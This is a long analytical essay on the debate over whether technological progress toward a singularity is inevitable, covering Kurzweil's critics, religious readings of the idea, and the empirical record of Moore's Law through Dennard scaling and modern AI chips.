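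A slow step limits the pace of progress only if the next invention has to wait for it. Suppose a new generation of some technology at first takes ten years to develop, its users take another ten to reorganise around it, and work on the next generation can't start until they have. If engineers halve the development time with every generation, the generations take 20 years, then 15, then 12.5, and eventually just over ten. Progress ends up steady, however good the tools become. Chip making avoids this delay because chip designers are among the first users of new computers, so Intel is the best example for Kurzweil's argument. Medicine fits More's argument better, because each new treatment has to wait for trials on patients.

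More could not say how long these obstacles would delay the transition, but guessed it might be a couple of years or twenty. He also expected them to weaken as the transition approached, once people understood their own minds and societies well enough to change them, so Kurzweil's equations might overstate early progress and understate progress near the end. Kurzweil calculated that their best guesses for the date were only about five years apart.

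Kurzweil and More disagreed more about whether anything could stop the process. Kurzweil thought scientific and technical progress was so deeply ingrained that halting it was essentially impossible. Besides the wars that had left the trends undisturbed, he cited the Great Depression, after which he said the economy returned to where it would have been anyway. But More had worried about a culture that turned against change, and neither wars nor depressions test that. Governments at war want better technology, and people in a depression have less money to spend on it but don't necessarily stop wanting it.

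Kurzweil's example of a ban is a closer test. He opposed banning therapeutic cloning, which would make stem cells from cloned embryos, but he thought the controversy had spurred work on turning one type of cell directly into another. Four years later, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned mouse skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, which seems to support Kurzweil's view. But Yamanaka had chosen his candidate genes using what researchers had learned from embryonic stem cells. His success therefore depended on research that no government had managed to stop everywhere, and it doesn't show that the work could have continued under a complete ban.

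More then made clear that he did not expect a worldwide halt either. He insisted on the difference between "inevitable" and "highly likely" because progress does stop in some places, and a smooth worldwide curve does not show what happens to people there, such as a woman who dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her treatment. Kurzweil said he strongly agreed.

By then the two men agreed on nearly everything except the word "inevitable", which More resisted for a practical reason. He knew advocates of life extension who apparently neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died, and he called such people passive singularitarians. He feared that otherwise rational people would be drawn to a singularity with a fixed date, brought about by others, as a form of salvation, and would stop feeling responsible for the future.

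### Yudkowsky's complaint

Four months later Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Kurzweil himself of something similar. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which hoped to influence how superhuman AI came about. In a mailing-list message titled *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that Kurzweil thought he had won an argument once the audience believed the singularity would happen. On that view, anyone who said "do this and the chances will improve" weakened the case, because the advice implied that things might go wrong without it.

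Yudkowsky thought this explained why Kurzweil spoke only of copying the brain. It is easier to convince an audience that scientists can copy a brain region by region than that someone will figure out how intelligence works. But figuring that out might produce AI sooner, which would matter to anyone who wanted to speed up its arrival.

The complaint is partly unfair. Kurzweil had told More that technology might go badly wrong on the way to the singularity, and that people had to strive to give the new intelligence human values. On this view, people can influence how the singularity turns out but not when it comes. Yudkowsky also relied on his own conversations with Kurzweil, which readers could not check, and he worked for an organisation that existed to influence the outcome.

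Yudkowsky also objected to the forecast itself. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said that the singularity would not begin to tear the fabric of human understanding until 2040. Yudkowsky had asked him why AIs that thought a million times faster than people, and so could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, would not speed up the development of technology. Kurzweil answered that their speed was another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the singularity was the ordinary progress of technology, in which industry would produce superhuman minds like any other product and then continue at its old pace.

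Kurzweil's formula largely supports this reading. Its doubling time shrinks so slowly that progress speeds up by only about a third between 2023 and 2045, the period in which he predicts machines will far surpass human thought.

The answer that Yudkowsky found so bizarre can still be defended. The growth of spending on computers during the twentieth century suggests that each doubling takes much more work than the last. If so, chip makers need ever more researchers to keep the same pace, and AIs could keep the curve on course by doing that work when there were no more people to hire. But the AIs' extra work would have to match the extra difficulty for decades, and Kurzweil gave no reason to expect that. The curve would bend upwards if they did more than was needed and flatten if they did less.

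### Which school depends on a law

In a 2007 essay for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky classified the disagreement by dividing believers in the singularity into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, John Smart | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive |
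| Event horizon | Vinge | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange | Nobody can predict anything that happens afterwards |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The process runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Only the strong claim about accelerating change depends on a law of progress. Its proponents predict dates by extrapolating a curve, so they need a reason why the curve must continue. The same school's core claim, that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect, would hold even if the trend might break.

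The event horizon involves no curve at all, except in the word "soon", which Vinge took from the record of computer hardware.

The strong claim about an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.99 others, the first leads to about a hundred in all and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.01, the thousandth round contains about 21,000 times as many improvements as the first. Whether the condition holds depends on how hard it is to improve a mind, and it can't be determined from a chart of past technology. Like Good's argument, the condition also implies no date.

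Yudkowsky's classification therefore protects his own school from the arguments over Moore's Law, but the school still faces the same objection as Good's argument, that improvements may get harder faster than the designers get better. If they did, the average would eventually fall below one, even if it had started well above.

### Progress as work

Some of the sharpest arguments for contingency came from the movement's left and from critics whom that wing was willing to publish, such as Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who taught at Berkeley. Carrico saw a great difference between people who believe in progress and people who work for it. *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty* (Hughes, 2010) quotes his 2005 essay at length. Carrico wrote that when people imagine progress as a natural force, the powerful can overlook the part that luck played in their success, and everyone finds it hard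 to see that a run of success might end.

In the blog post *Guarding Against Technoprogressive Avant-Gardism* (2005), Carrico concluded that if technical development is a social struggle before anything else, people who want it to serve progressive ends should unite around democracy and fairness rather than enthusiasm for a particular technology.

In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, an essay in the journal *Existenz*, Carrico (2013) argues that there is no such thing as technology in general. There are only particular techniques, and at any time some are accelerating while others stall or disappear, so he thinks it makes no sense to say that technology accelerates. Each technique depends on people to fund, test, regulate, maintain and distribute it, and any of these efforts can fail. In his view, talk of acceleration hides this work. He calls Moore's Law, as futurists use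 it, a "destiny engine" because they treat it as a guarantee that AI will arrive whether or not their ideas about intelligence are sound. He lists earlier promises of the same kind, including nuclear power too cheap to meter, the paperless office, and a life of leisure once machines did the work.

The argument that there is no such thing as technology in general does little to weaken Moore's Law, which counts transistors on a chip. It is a strong objection to Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, because that claim gives no unit for measuring progress.

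The example of leisure also shows that a forecast can be accurate while the benefits people expect from it fail to appear. Machines did become far more productive, so a forecast of rising productivity would have been right. But as Carrico says, how much of the gain workers received, and whether they took it as free time, depended on wage bargaining and taxes.

His view of AI has held up poorly. He thought Moore's Law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent machine than a growing pile of sand or abacuses. Researchers have since made AI much more capable by using more computation. They had to choose to do this and find the money, which fits his point about work, but the hardware mattered much more than he allowed.

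### Verdoux against progress

Philippe Verdoux went further than Carrico and argued that progress in the ordinary sense, a record of improvement in human life, had not happened. His *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009) gives three arguments, drawn from the future, the way people write history, and anthropology.

In his argument from the future, Verdoux counted the ways humanity could destroy itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed 23 categories of existential risk, meaning events that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. Before 1945 there had been one or two, such as the impact of a large asteroid. Verdoux calculated that the number of categories would rise 12- to 23-fold over the century to 2045. He then reasoned that if the gravest risks come from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and if those fields are developing exponentially,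 the risks must be growing exponentially too. He called the possible result an existential risk singularity.

The count is weak evidence. Four of the 23 categories are labelled as something unforeseen, and anyone could raise or lower the total by splitting or merging the others. Verdoux also cites estimates by three thinkers, who put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent within 500 years, at least 25 per cent within 100, and 50 per cent within the present century. Spread evenly, these come to about 0.07, 0.3 and 0.7 per cent a year. Because they are different people's opinions from about the same time, they can't show that the risk is rising, although all of them are far higher than the risk from asteroids. Exponential growth in technology also doesn't imply exponential growth in risk, because defences may improve too and no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

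Even so, the argument is awkward for Kurzweil. If his law held, it would apply to weapons and accidents as much as to medicine, and the equations don't determine whether the harm or the benefit would be greater.

In his historical argument, Verdoux says that writers who see progress count the problems technology solves and leave out the ones it creates. His example is grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of tiny self-copying machines that consumes the living world. Kurzweil discusses building other tiny machines to stop the swarm. If that worked, Verdoux writes, people would be about as safe as they were before anyone invented the swarm, yet a historian might record the defence as a great advance. Counting both kinds of problem is a good rule for judging claims of improvement, but it does not prove that the problems technology creates outweigh the ones it solves.

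Verdoux's anthropological argument is that Kurzweil measures progress from a low point. Kurzweil asks who would want to return to the short, disease-filled lives of a couple of centuries ago. Verdoux replies that hardly anyone proposes this. The most radical critics of technology look back to hunter-gatherers, and he cites the anthropologist Mark Cohen's evidence that health declined after people took up farming and improved only very late. His claim that the recent gains went mostly to the affluent West is weaker, because world life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 70 when he was writing, and many of the largest gains were in poor countries.

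Verdoux nonetheless remained a transhumanist. He thought the movement's programme would raise the risk of self-destruction, but that every alternative would raise it more. A ban on genetic engineering, for example, would have to be worldwide and would drive research underground, to amateurs less careful than professional scientists. He called his position rational capitulationism. James Hughes, a sociologist and a leading figure on the movement's left, accepted much of the criticism but complained that capitulation would never inspire anyone.

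More asked whether rapid technical change was certain to come. Verdoux asked instead whether it made life better, a question that would remain open even if Kurzweil were right about the pace of change.

### Development without a guarantee

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) recommends the term "technological development" in place of "progress", because "progress" implies that things are getting better, and a growth in capabilities does not by itself make them better. Even if growth in capabilities and improvement have gone together in the past, he sees no reason to assume that they always will.

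He did think that technology gives history a direction, since useful information accumulates from one generation to the next. But he allowed that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or be replaced by a slow trickle of inventions. He thought the end point was more predictable. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that unless scientific and technical work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A neglected line of research may be delayed for a long time, but he expected general advances to eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort would be enough.

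This conjecture is the most careful claim of necessity in the transhumanist literature of the period, but it falls short of a law of progress. It applies only if research continues, and people could stop it. Bostrom also says it could be false, for instance if some possible technology were too difficult to develop, however long people tried. It gives no dates either. He remarks that we may not know where a traveller will be after one hour even though we know where she will be after five. The conjecture is about the long run, while Kurzweil was forecasting the nearer term.

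In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association) adopted a similarly cautious version of the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's official statement of beliefs. Hughes, who voted for it, prints the old and new wording together.

The 1998 text held that people had a better chance of turning technology to their advantage by embracing it than by trying to ban it. It also said it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions kept the benefits from arriving, or if a disaster or war involving advanced technology drove intelligent life extinct. The declaration had therefore never promised inevitable progress. The 2009 text drops the complaint about technophobia and gives the dangers far more room. It states that "not all change is progress" and calls for research into the risks, public deliberation, and a social order able to carry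 out responsible decisions.

Hughes saw this as one side of a conflict that transhumanists had inherited from the Enlightenment. The Marquis de Condorcet wrote in the 1790s that the progress of the human mind might vary in speed but would never be reversed while the Earth kept its place in the solar system. Other thinkers then, including Diderot, thought humanity might just as easily sink back into inertia. Hughes shared Condorcet's aim but agreed with the doubters that progress was not inevitable. He dated the change of mood among transhumanists to the collapse of the dot-com boom in 2000.

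### Who makes the future

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, asks who or what, other than a law of progress, transhumanists since the 1960s have expected to bring about the posthuman future. She studied mainly American writing on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence, and found three conceptions of the future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar.

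In the Promethean future, individuals make history and are completely free to remake themselves with technology. Someone who pays to be frozen makes such a choice, but then depends entirely on what others invent and so resembles More's passive singularitarian.

In the spontaneous future, the market drives history by combining knowledge that no individual has. More's 1991 essay on spontaneous order is a clear example. It opens by presenting spontaneous order as a constraint on how transhumanists may pursue their goals, which makes it a rule that people can break.

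In the scalar future, people shape history by adding up everyone's interests over the very long term, so scale decides most questions. If humanity's survival would allow ten trillion future people to live, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten million lives on average, more than most projects that help people now. This arithmetic makes sense only if the outcome is open, because no one could change the risk if a law guaranteed survival or extinction.

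Taillandier argues that all three are versions of postwar liberalism and that they partly conflict. In policy, for example, a believer in the market would abolish the drug regulator, as More wanted, while someone who adds up long-term interests might want a stronger regulator for anything that could cause extinction. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, a companion essay, traces a related range of ideas, from revolutionary change to protecting civilisation against existential risk. The *Extropian Principles* and the 2009 declaration differ in roughly the same way.

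Kurzweil's view does not fit easily into any of the three. He holds that evolution drives history and continues through technology, with individuals and markets as its means. The spontaneous future comes closest, since nobody steers it either, but More thought a market order could break down.

The movement's earlier history also suggests that transhumanists' views about what will drive progress follow politics more than evidence. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces modern transhumanism to British socialists after the First World War, among them the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Bernal hoped that scientific planning, ideally on the Soviet model, would lead humanity to a future in space. During and after the Cold War, liberals adopted the same hopes but relied on markets to fulfil them. Bell and Taillandier also find that both groups gave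 scientific or economic elites a special role in choosing humanity's priorities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the result is either spontaneous or inevitable.

### The charge of religion

In 2002, More worried that the idea of a singularity would attract people who wanted a Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry the faithful away. Kurzweil suggested that perhaps people had an inclination towards salvation in order to anticipate the singularity, and that religions had hijacked it. More asked who could have given humans an inclination for such a purpose. Kurzweil then described the inclination as a survival tool for a species able to extend its own abilities. That may be so, but evolution can only favour what was useful in the past, so a yearning for transcendence is not evidence that transcendence is coming.

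Hughes connected the singularity to the Enlightenment faith in progress. Following the historian Carl Becker, he treated that faith as a secular form of the Christian expectation that history will end in the Kingdom of God. In a 2008 essay he had named four biases that such beliefs encourage: certainty of utopia, certainty of apocalypse, fatalism about human effort, and belief in the almost magical power of particular people or actions. He found utopian certainty and fatalism in Kurzweil's followers, and Yudkowsky had already accused Kurzweil of leaving nothing for people to do. But Hughes also found the belief in almost magical power among some followers of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, who thought its work on friendly AI could prevent the apocalypse and bring about utopia.

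Carrico matched transhumanist hopes to the attributes of God: superintelligence to omniscience, the enhanced and nearly immortal body to omnipotence, and unlimited abundance to perfect goodness.

The most detailed comparison is in Nyirkos (2025), *Historical periodization, the end of history, and the future of transhumanism*, which sets Kurzweil's six epochs beside the scheme of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot in Calabria. Joachim divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and he supported the division with calculations from the Bible. His disciples reckoned that 42 generations had led up to David and 42 more to Jesus, so the present age should also last 42. At 30 years per generation, they expected the last age to begin in 1260. Nyirkos sees the same pattern in Kurzweil, with a preparation, a transition, and a final age in which the universe becomes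 spiritual. He also thinks the title *The Singularity Is Near* echoes "the Kingdom of God is near".

Some of this resemblance comes from how Nyirkos makes the comparison. Kurzweil has six epochs, which Nyirkos groups into three. Nearly any story about the past, present and future can be told in three parts, and Nyirkos concedes that telling such a story does not make someone a follower of Joachim.

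Even if a forecast does resemble a religious belief, that would not make it false. Johannes Kepler searched for simple proportions in the planets' orbits because he believed God had built the world on geometrical harmonies, and his laws of planetary motion are correct. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about readers who call the singularity a religion for geeks without having understood any of the three theses. His complaint was fair, since a critic could directly attack the premises of each thesis.

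The religious reading affects how much weight to give to belief in a singularity. If people find the prospect of salvation attractive whether or not it is true, the number and confidence of those who expect a singularity are very weak evidence that one is coming. That attraction is also a reason to examine closely every choice a forecaster made, such as which events to plot and which multiple of human brainpower to call the singularity. The religious reading also bears on conduct, since More's complaint about people who skipped exercise while waiting for a cure would stand even if the cure arrived on time.

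There is also a statistical argument that does not depend on theology. Joachim's disciples, Henry Adams and von Foerster's group each found a pattern in the past and extended it to a date in the fairly near future. The dates were 1260, 1921 and 2026, and each pattern failed. That is a poor record for the method, though three cases are few, and Joachim's disciples had nothing to measure between one age and the next. They assumed that all ages last the same number of generations, and they could not test this until the year came. Kurzweil's date depends on the price-performance of computers continuing its trend, which anyone can check every year.

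## Is Moore's Law a law? The evidence since 2002

Ilkka Tuomi, who had spent fourteen years at Nokia, made an early check of this kind in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). He tested Moore's Law rather than Kurzweil's longer curve, and concluded that the law had no end in sight because it had never accurately described the industry.

Moore's Law is hard to test partly because people use the name for several different claims. Moore changed what he counted between 1965 and 1975. By the 1990s others were saying that the power of a processor doubled every 18 months, or that the power of a whole computer did, or that the price of computing halved in that time. One of these claims can be true while another is false, since a computer with a processor twice as fast may run no faster if its memory and software haven't kept up.

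### Tuomi's data and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi plotted the transistor counts of Intel's processors from 1971 onwards, including the many variants that most charts leave out. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then jumped because Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. One version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and its successor a couple of months later had 19 million.

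The pace was therefore uneven, but the average was close to Moore's. The first chip in the series had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24 or 25 months.

Tuomi's strongest argument was about prices. Economists adjust computer prices for quality, so a faster machine at last year's price counts as a price cut. By one such estimate, desktop computers became 18 per cent cheaper each year from 1976 to 1989, 34 per cent from 1989 to 1994, and 41 per cent from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi took these figures to mean that prices halved every 50, 28 and 24 months in the three periods, never as fast as every 18 months.

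He made an arithmetic slip. A price that falls by 41 per cent a year stands at 59 per cent of its old level after one year and 35 per cent after two, so it halves in about 16 months. The correct halving times for the three periods are about 42, 20 and 16 months. By these figures, prices in the late 1990s fell faster than the popular version of the law requires. However, the economist Ariel Pakes, whose work Tuomi also cites, estimated a fall of only 17 per cent a year for 1995 to 2000, or a halving time of about 45 months. Two careful methods applied to nearly the same years thus gave halving times that differ by a factor of almost three.

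The economist Arnold Kling read Tuomi's data as showing a doubling time closer to three years than to 18 months, and pointed out how much this matters for Kurzweil. From 2002 to 2029, doubling every 18 months would multiply computing power by about 260,000, while doubling every three years would multiply it by 512. With the arithmetic corrected, the price data support the slower rate only for the years before 1989.

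Emerson (2003), in *Technological Acceleration*, announced a Stanford debate between Kurzweil, Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton on whether acceleration was a hidden law of nature. Kurzweil also replied to Tuomi in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003). He thought Tuomi's target was too narrow, because the law of accelerating returns concerned how much computation a fixed sum buys, whatever the technology. He published his own doubling times in *The Singularity Is Near*.

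| Measure | Tuomi's data | Kurzweil (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | 22, 33, then 54 months; 24–25 overall | 24 months |
| Instructions per second | about 36 months, 1971 to early 1990s | 22 months |
| Price | PC, adjusted for quality: 42, 20, then 16 months (corrected) | Single transistor: 19 months |

Kurzweil is right about transistors over the whole period, and Tuomi is right that no single doubling time fits all parts of it. They differ on instructions per second because Tuomi included the cheap and low-power versions of each chip, while charts of progress usually show the fastest.

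Kurzweil and Tuomi disagree about price because they measure different things. Tuomi uses quality-adjusted prices, which measure what improvements are worth to buyers. If people will pay only 20 per cent more for a computer that is twice as fast, his measure records a 20 per cent improvement, while Kurzweil's, which counts calculations per dollar, records a doubling. Kurzweil's measure is the right one for estimating when a machine will perform as many calculations as a brain, but Tuomi's is better for judging how much computers have improved people's lives. Growth in calculations per dollar therefore can't support a claim about progress in general.

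In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) independently supported Kurzweil on Kurzweil's own measure. He estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since calculation by hand. But he also found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster growth afterward. Kurzweil's formula has the growth rate rising smoothly through the whole century, and Kurzweil had cited the war as a shock that did not disturb the trend.

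### A forecast that became a target

A doubling every two years for three decades needs explaining, even if it was uneven. Mollick (2006) attributes part of the regularity to how people plotted the data. In 1975 Moore plotted only chips near the limit of what factories could make, and his chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because designers had not found products complex enough to reach that limit. In 1977 his Intel partner Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in *Science* and used a similar one in *Scientific American*, without explaining the selection, so readers saw what looked like almost twenty years of unbroken growth in chips generally. The products people plotted also changed with the industry, from early logic circuits to memory chips and later processors. Mollick concludes that Moore's Law was a series of different laws under one name.

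Tuomi adds that the 1975 confirmation was doubtful. Moore had forecast 65,000 components, but the memory chip he cited stored 16,384 bits, and Intel soon withdrew the chip. Mollick nevertheless calls the forecast quite accurate. At worst, if each bit counts as one component, the forecast was too high by a factor of four, or two doublings, which put the industry two years behind after ten years.

From the late 1970s the regularity was real, not just a result of how the data were presented. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. The curve explained 76 per cent of the variation.

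In *Knowing Machines*, published in the 1990s, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described steady technical trends as self-fulfilling prophecies, which last partly because engineers expect them to. The designer of the ETA 10 supercomputer told him that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor, because supercomputer makers expected speeds to rise tenfold every five years. An expert on chips expected the components to become four times faster, so the designer used enough processors in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

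Such an expectation also limited how fast designers tried to make their machines. A still faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and designers could judge from the common estimate how much speed was enough. MacKenzie compares a technological trend to a social institution, which continues because people plan on it continuing.

Chip makers and their suppliers particularly need such plans. A company that makes lenses for printing circuits must start work years before any chip maker buys them, and it has to finish when the other equipment is ready but before its customers go elsewhere. A shared date lets the companies time their work together. The historian Christophe Lécuyer, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), argues that Moore deliberately promoted his law for this reason, because Intel could keep to it only if other companies developed the materials and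 machines. Moore and his closest associates also helped set up the national and international roadmaps in which the industry listed what it would need and when.

Companies that ran ahead of the schedule or fell behind it lost ground to competitors. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government paid about a quarter of a billion dollars towards a joint research programme for five electronics companies. For the next generation of memory chips, which held 64 kilobits, most American makers tried to introduce new techniques that would also serve the generation after, and were delayed. The Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for memory chips. Mollick thinks that without the Japanese companies the whole generation would have come out late, as earlier ones had when every American company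 ran into trouble.

This history supports the view that progress is contingent, since a government programme and a trade rivalry kept the trend on course. It also gives some support to Kurzweil's claim that progress flows around obstacles. Intel gave up memory chips in the mid-1980s rather than spend $400 million on new factories, and memory kept doubling without it. The trend could survive the loss of any one company as long as others had a reason to take its place.

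An industry can miss a target it has agreed on, and MacKenzie acknowledged that many widely held predictions fail. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected that the fastest circuits on a processor would run at about 29 gigahertz (29 billion cycles a second) in 2016. Desktop processors that year ran at around 4 gigahertz. The industry shared the expectation and had a strong commercial interest in meeting it, but the chips would have overheated.

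In an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly asks whether such curves are self-fulfilling or reveal something deeper in technology. His example is a curve of rising speeds that pointed to satellites and a Moon landing decades before most enthusiasts expected them. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, as the curve had projected, and Americans reached the Moon twelve years later. But for half a century after 1969, no crew travelled faster than the Apollo astronauts, because governments that had won or lost the race no longer wanted to pay for it.

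### Eighteen times as many researchers

In the 1998 debate, Robin Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on how the number of chip researchers had grown. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) supplied them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They added up the research spending of the main chip makers and equipment suppliers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then used a simple equation:

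growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The number of transistors on a chip had grown at a steady 35 per cent a year, doubling every two years, while the number of researchers had risen 18-fold since 1971. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by about 7 per cent a year. The equation implies that if the industry had employed only as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, the number of transistors would have grown by about 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 36 years.

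The exact figure depends on the assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much. If they partly duplicate one another's work, some of the measured decline comes from crowding rather than from harder problems. Either way, keeping up the doubling took more and more people. The comparison also measures growth in percentages, since an exponential law predicts a constant percentage rate. In absolute terms, a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971.

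These figures are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's 2002 equations, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. An 18-fold rise in research should have raised growth from 35 per cent a year to more than 600 per cent, but growth did not rise.

He could reply that his law already assumes that better returns attract more investment. This describes the industry well, since sales of each generation of chips paid for research on the next, but only while customers kept buying. Research effort had to double about every ten years to maintain the pace. A process that needs this much additional work does not continue on its own, and the supply of researchers can't double every decade forever unless machines begin to do the research.

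### Forecasting with error bands

Walden Rhines, a veteran of the chip industry, has also defended inevitability, attributing the falling cost of a transistor to a learning curve, according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. He wrote that the industry will keep cutting the cost because "we inevitably do since we always have". The article suggests that Soviet engineers cut off from the West would have achieved exponential cost reductions too, though perhaps at another pace. This can't be tested against Soviet history, because Soviet industry copied Western computers and chips from the late 1960s.

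In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled, a pattern known as a learning curve. Wright's law relates cost to the total number built, whereas Moore's Law, generalised to other technologies, relates cost to time. If people stopped buying a technology, its cost would keep falling under Moore's Law but almost stop falling under Wright's.

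Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik tested Moore's law and Wright's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to plastics and beer. For each one, they fitted six proposed laws to the data up to a given year, forecast the years that followed, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast, in a similar way for very different products.

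The two laws nearly tied because production of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially, which made the laws hard to distinguish. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is total production, and x grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's Law with a rate of w × g.

The distinction still matters for forecasting. If a product's cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11 per cent a year. If demand weakens and production doubles only every four years, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 5 per cent a year, while extrapolating the old trend would still give 11. A smooth past cost curve may therefore depend on growing sales, even if this can't be seen from the curve itself.

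Farmer and François Lafond (2016) worked out how far such forecasts can be trusted in *How predictable is technological progress?* They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock that later years do not undo. If the shocks are independent and typically of size K, and the forecaster has estimated the drift from m years of data, the variance of the error after τ years is

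K² (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in the estimated drift. The second matters more the further ahead one forecasts, and the two are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data used to estimate the drift.

The table applies the formula to an invented case in which price-performance has doubled every two years on average for 20 years. K is 0.2, so growth in a typical year is about 20 percentage points above or below the average.

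| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% band: multiply or divide by | Same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7-fold | 2.7 | ±2.8 |
| 10 | 32-fold | 4.6 | ±4.4 |
| 25 | 5,800-fold | 19 | ±8.5 |
| 50 | 34 million-fold | 179 | ±15 |

Even if the trend is steady and the threshold is known exactly, a date forecast 25 years ahead has an uncertainty band about 17 years wide. Farmer and Lafond found that actual forecast errors were larger than independent shocks would produce, because a good or bad year tends to affect the next one, so they widened their bands.

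With that correction, the forecast errors for 53 technologies followed nearly the same distribution once they were scaled for each technology's volatility. This is impressive evidence that technical trends are worth extrapolating, but it covers only technologies that had been improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and set aside 13 whose costs had shown no clear decline, and nobody knows in advance which group a new technology will join.

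The forecasts' success does not require a law of progress. They use a drift estimated from past data rather than derived from a principle, and their band includes futures in which progress slows down. A weather forecaster can be right to give a 70 per cent chance of rain without believing that rain is inevitable. Kurzweil gave a single year for each hardware threshold, though he could have given each date with a band of this kind.

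### Chips after Dennard scaling

Kurzweil's 2001 explanation of why computing power doubled every year relied partly on transistors getting faster, and that part failed within about five years.

It had depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. Shrink every dimension by 30 per cent, and C and V can each fall by 30 per cent while f rises by about 43 per cent. The power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip is faster and no hotter.

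Around 2005 engineers found that they could hardly lower the voltage any more, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With V fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1, so each transistor would use as much power as before and a chip with twice as many would produce twice the heat. Chip makers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's Pentium 4 passed 3 GHz in 2002, and it took 22 years for speeds to double, with the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reaching about 6 GHz in short bursts.

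Transistor counts held up much better. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, compared with the Pentium 4's 42 million, so the count still doubled about every two years. But the H100 is also nearly four times as large, and the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 29 months. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of chip.

The cost of a transistor, the subject of Moore's original argument, is more disputed. Milind Shah of Google told a conference in 2023 that it had stopped falling with the generation of chips introduced around 2012. Intel's Mark Bohr had said in 2017 that his company's costs were still falling. If Shah is right, Moore's Law in its 1965 form, which depended on components getting cheaper, ended more than a decade ago, even though companies kept putting more transistors on each chip.

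Computing kept getting cheaper anyway, because designers changed what the transistors did. Graphics processors do thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold gain over ten years in the speed of its chips on AI tasks. He attributed a factor of 16 to storing numbers in fewer bits, 12.5 to more specialised instructions, 2 to skipping calculations with zeros and only 2.5 to better manufacturing.

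Kurzweil would count this, with some justification, as a new paradigm replacing an exhausted one. He expected the next paradigm to be three-dimensional chips, taking over in about 2013, and Samsung began mass-producing memory with stacked layers of cells that year. But processors still place almost all their transistors in a single layer, and their gains came mostly from parallel designs.

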